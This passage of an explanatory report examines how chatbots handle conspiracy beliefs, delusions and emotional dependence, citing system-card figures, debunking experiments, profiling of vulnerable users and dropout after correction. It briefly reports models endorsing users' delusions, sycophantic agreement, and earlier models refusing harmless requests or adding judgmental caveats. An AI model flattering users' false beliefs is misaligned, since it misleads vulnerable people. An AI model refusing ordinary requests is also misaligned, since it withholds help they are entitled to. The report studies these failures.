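OpenAI's most detailed figures concern the October 2025 update to GPT-5. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that the model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. According to The Decoder, the share of replies that met those standards in conversations about emotional dependence on AI rose from 50% to 97%. The result on emotional dependence matters for the advice to point users to other people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs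 of heightened emotional attachment to it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of its tests of difficult conversations. GPT-6 Astra improved significantly on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, so the error rates do not show how often ordinary users get a bad reply.

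The companies' figures cannot be compared with each other because each company wrote its own tests. On DelusionEval, the outside test described in the previous section, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions more often than the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models tested.

All these measurements mainly concern mental illness, self-harm and emotional dependence, not conspiracy theories.

### When the suspicion is right

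A chatbot that is good at debunking could also talk people out of true beliefs. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to argue against whatever theory a participant named. About 1% of participants named a true one, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, but their belief did not fall significantly. The effect on them differed from the effect on everyone else by about 21 points.

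This finding is reassuring, but the study involved few people and well-documented conspiracies. A model's training data covers MK Ultra, whereas nobody may yet have investigated the warehouse. If the chatbot says there is no evidence of a plot, the worker may conclude that there was none. If the owners did break the law, that answer could cost her compensation.

The chatbot should therefore distinguish a claim that the evidence contradicts from one that nobody has checked. It should not try to debunk either kind. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot that only informed people worked about as well as the one that tried to persuade them, so a chatbot that aims for accuracy seems to lose little. Helping the worker obtain records is useful whether or not she is right.

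### Responding to hardship without profiling

To protect threatened users, a company might try to identify them, for instance by searching old conversations for signs of debt or illness. People who tell a chatbot about an eviction may not expect the company to label them as vulnerable. The label could also be wrong, just as some models made wrong judgements about delusions in the study by Aquilina and colleagues.

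Companies already do some profiling for safety. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and it applies stricter rules to users it predicts are under 18. Such profiling is defensible when someone may be planning suicide or violence, since a single message may not reveal the danger. The case is much weaker for conspiracy beliefs, because nobody has shown that a chatbot's agreement affects people in hardship more than others, or that people in hardship need different facts.

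A chatbot can avoid most of the problem by applying the same standard of accuracy to everyone and responding to hardship only when the user mentions it. If the worker says she has lost her job, the chatbot should offer more comfort and practical help without changing its judgement of the evidence. A user who doesn't mention her troubles will miss some of that help but will still get an accurate answer.

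### Whether correction drives people away

A person who has just lost her job may leave if a chatbot corrects her, and then look for one that agrees. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* slightly supports this worry. About 5% of people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, compared with 2% of those who discussed something unrelated and 1% of those who read a single debunking message. Since the single message also corrected people but had the lowest dropout rate, the length of the conversation may have mattered more than the correction.

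Even if everyone who left had kept their original belief, the dialogue would still have lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the unrelated chat. But the researchers paid these people to stay, while the worker can close the window whenever she likes. The 2024 article also acknowledges that many committed believers are unlikely to choose such a conversation.

The sycophancy experiments described earlier had mixed results on whether people prefer the more agreeable chatbot, but people did tend to see a disagreeable one as biased. Tone may therefore matter more in ordinary life than it did in the debunking experiments. Warmth did little to change the minds of people who stayed to the end, but it might determine who stays. This is a reason for the chatbot to begin with sympathy and with what the worker has got right, and to keep the correction short. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length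 of the replies did not noticeably weaken their effect. The chatbot should still correct her, because the sympathetic conversations without facts barely changed anyone's beliefs.
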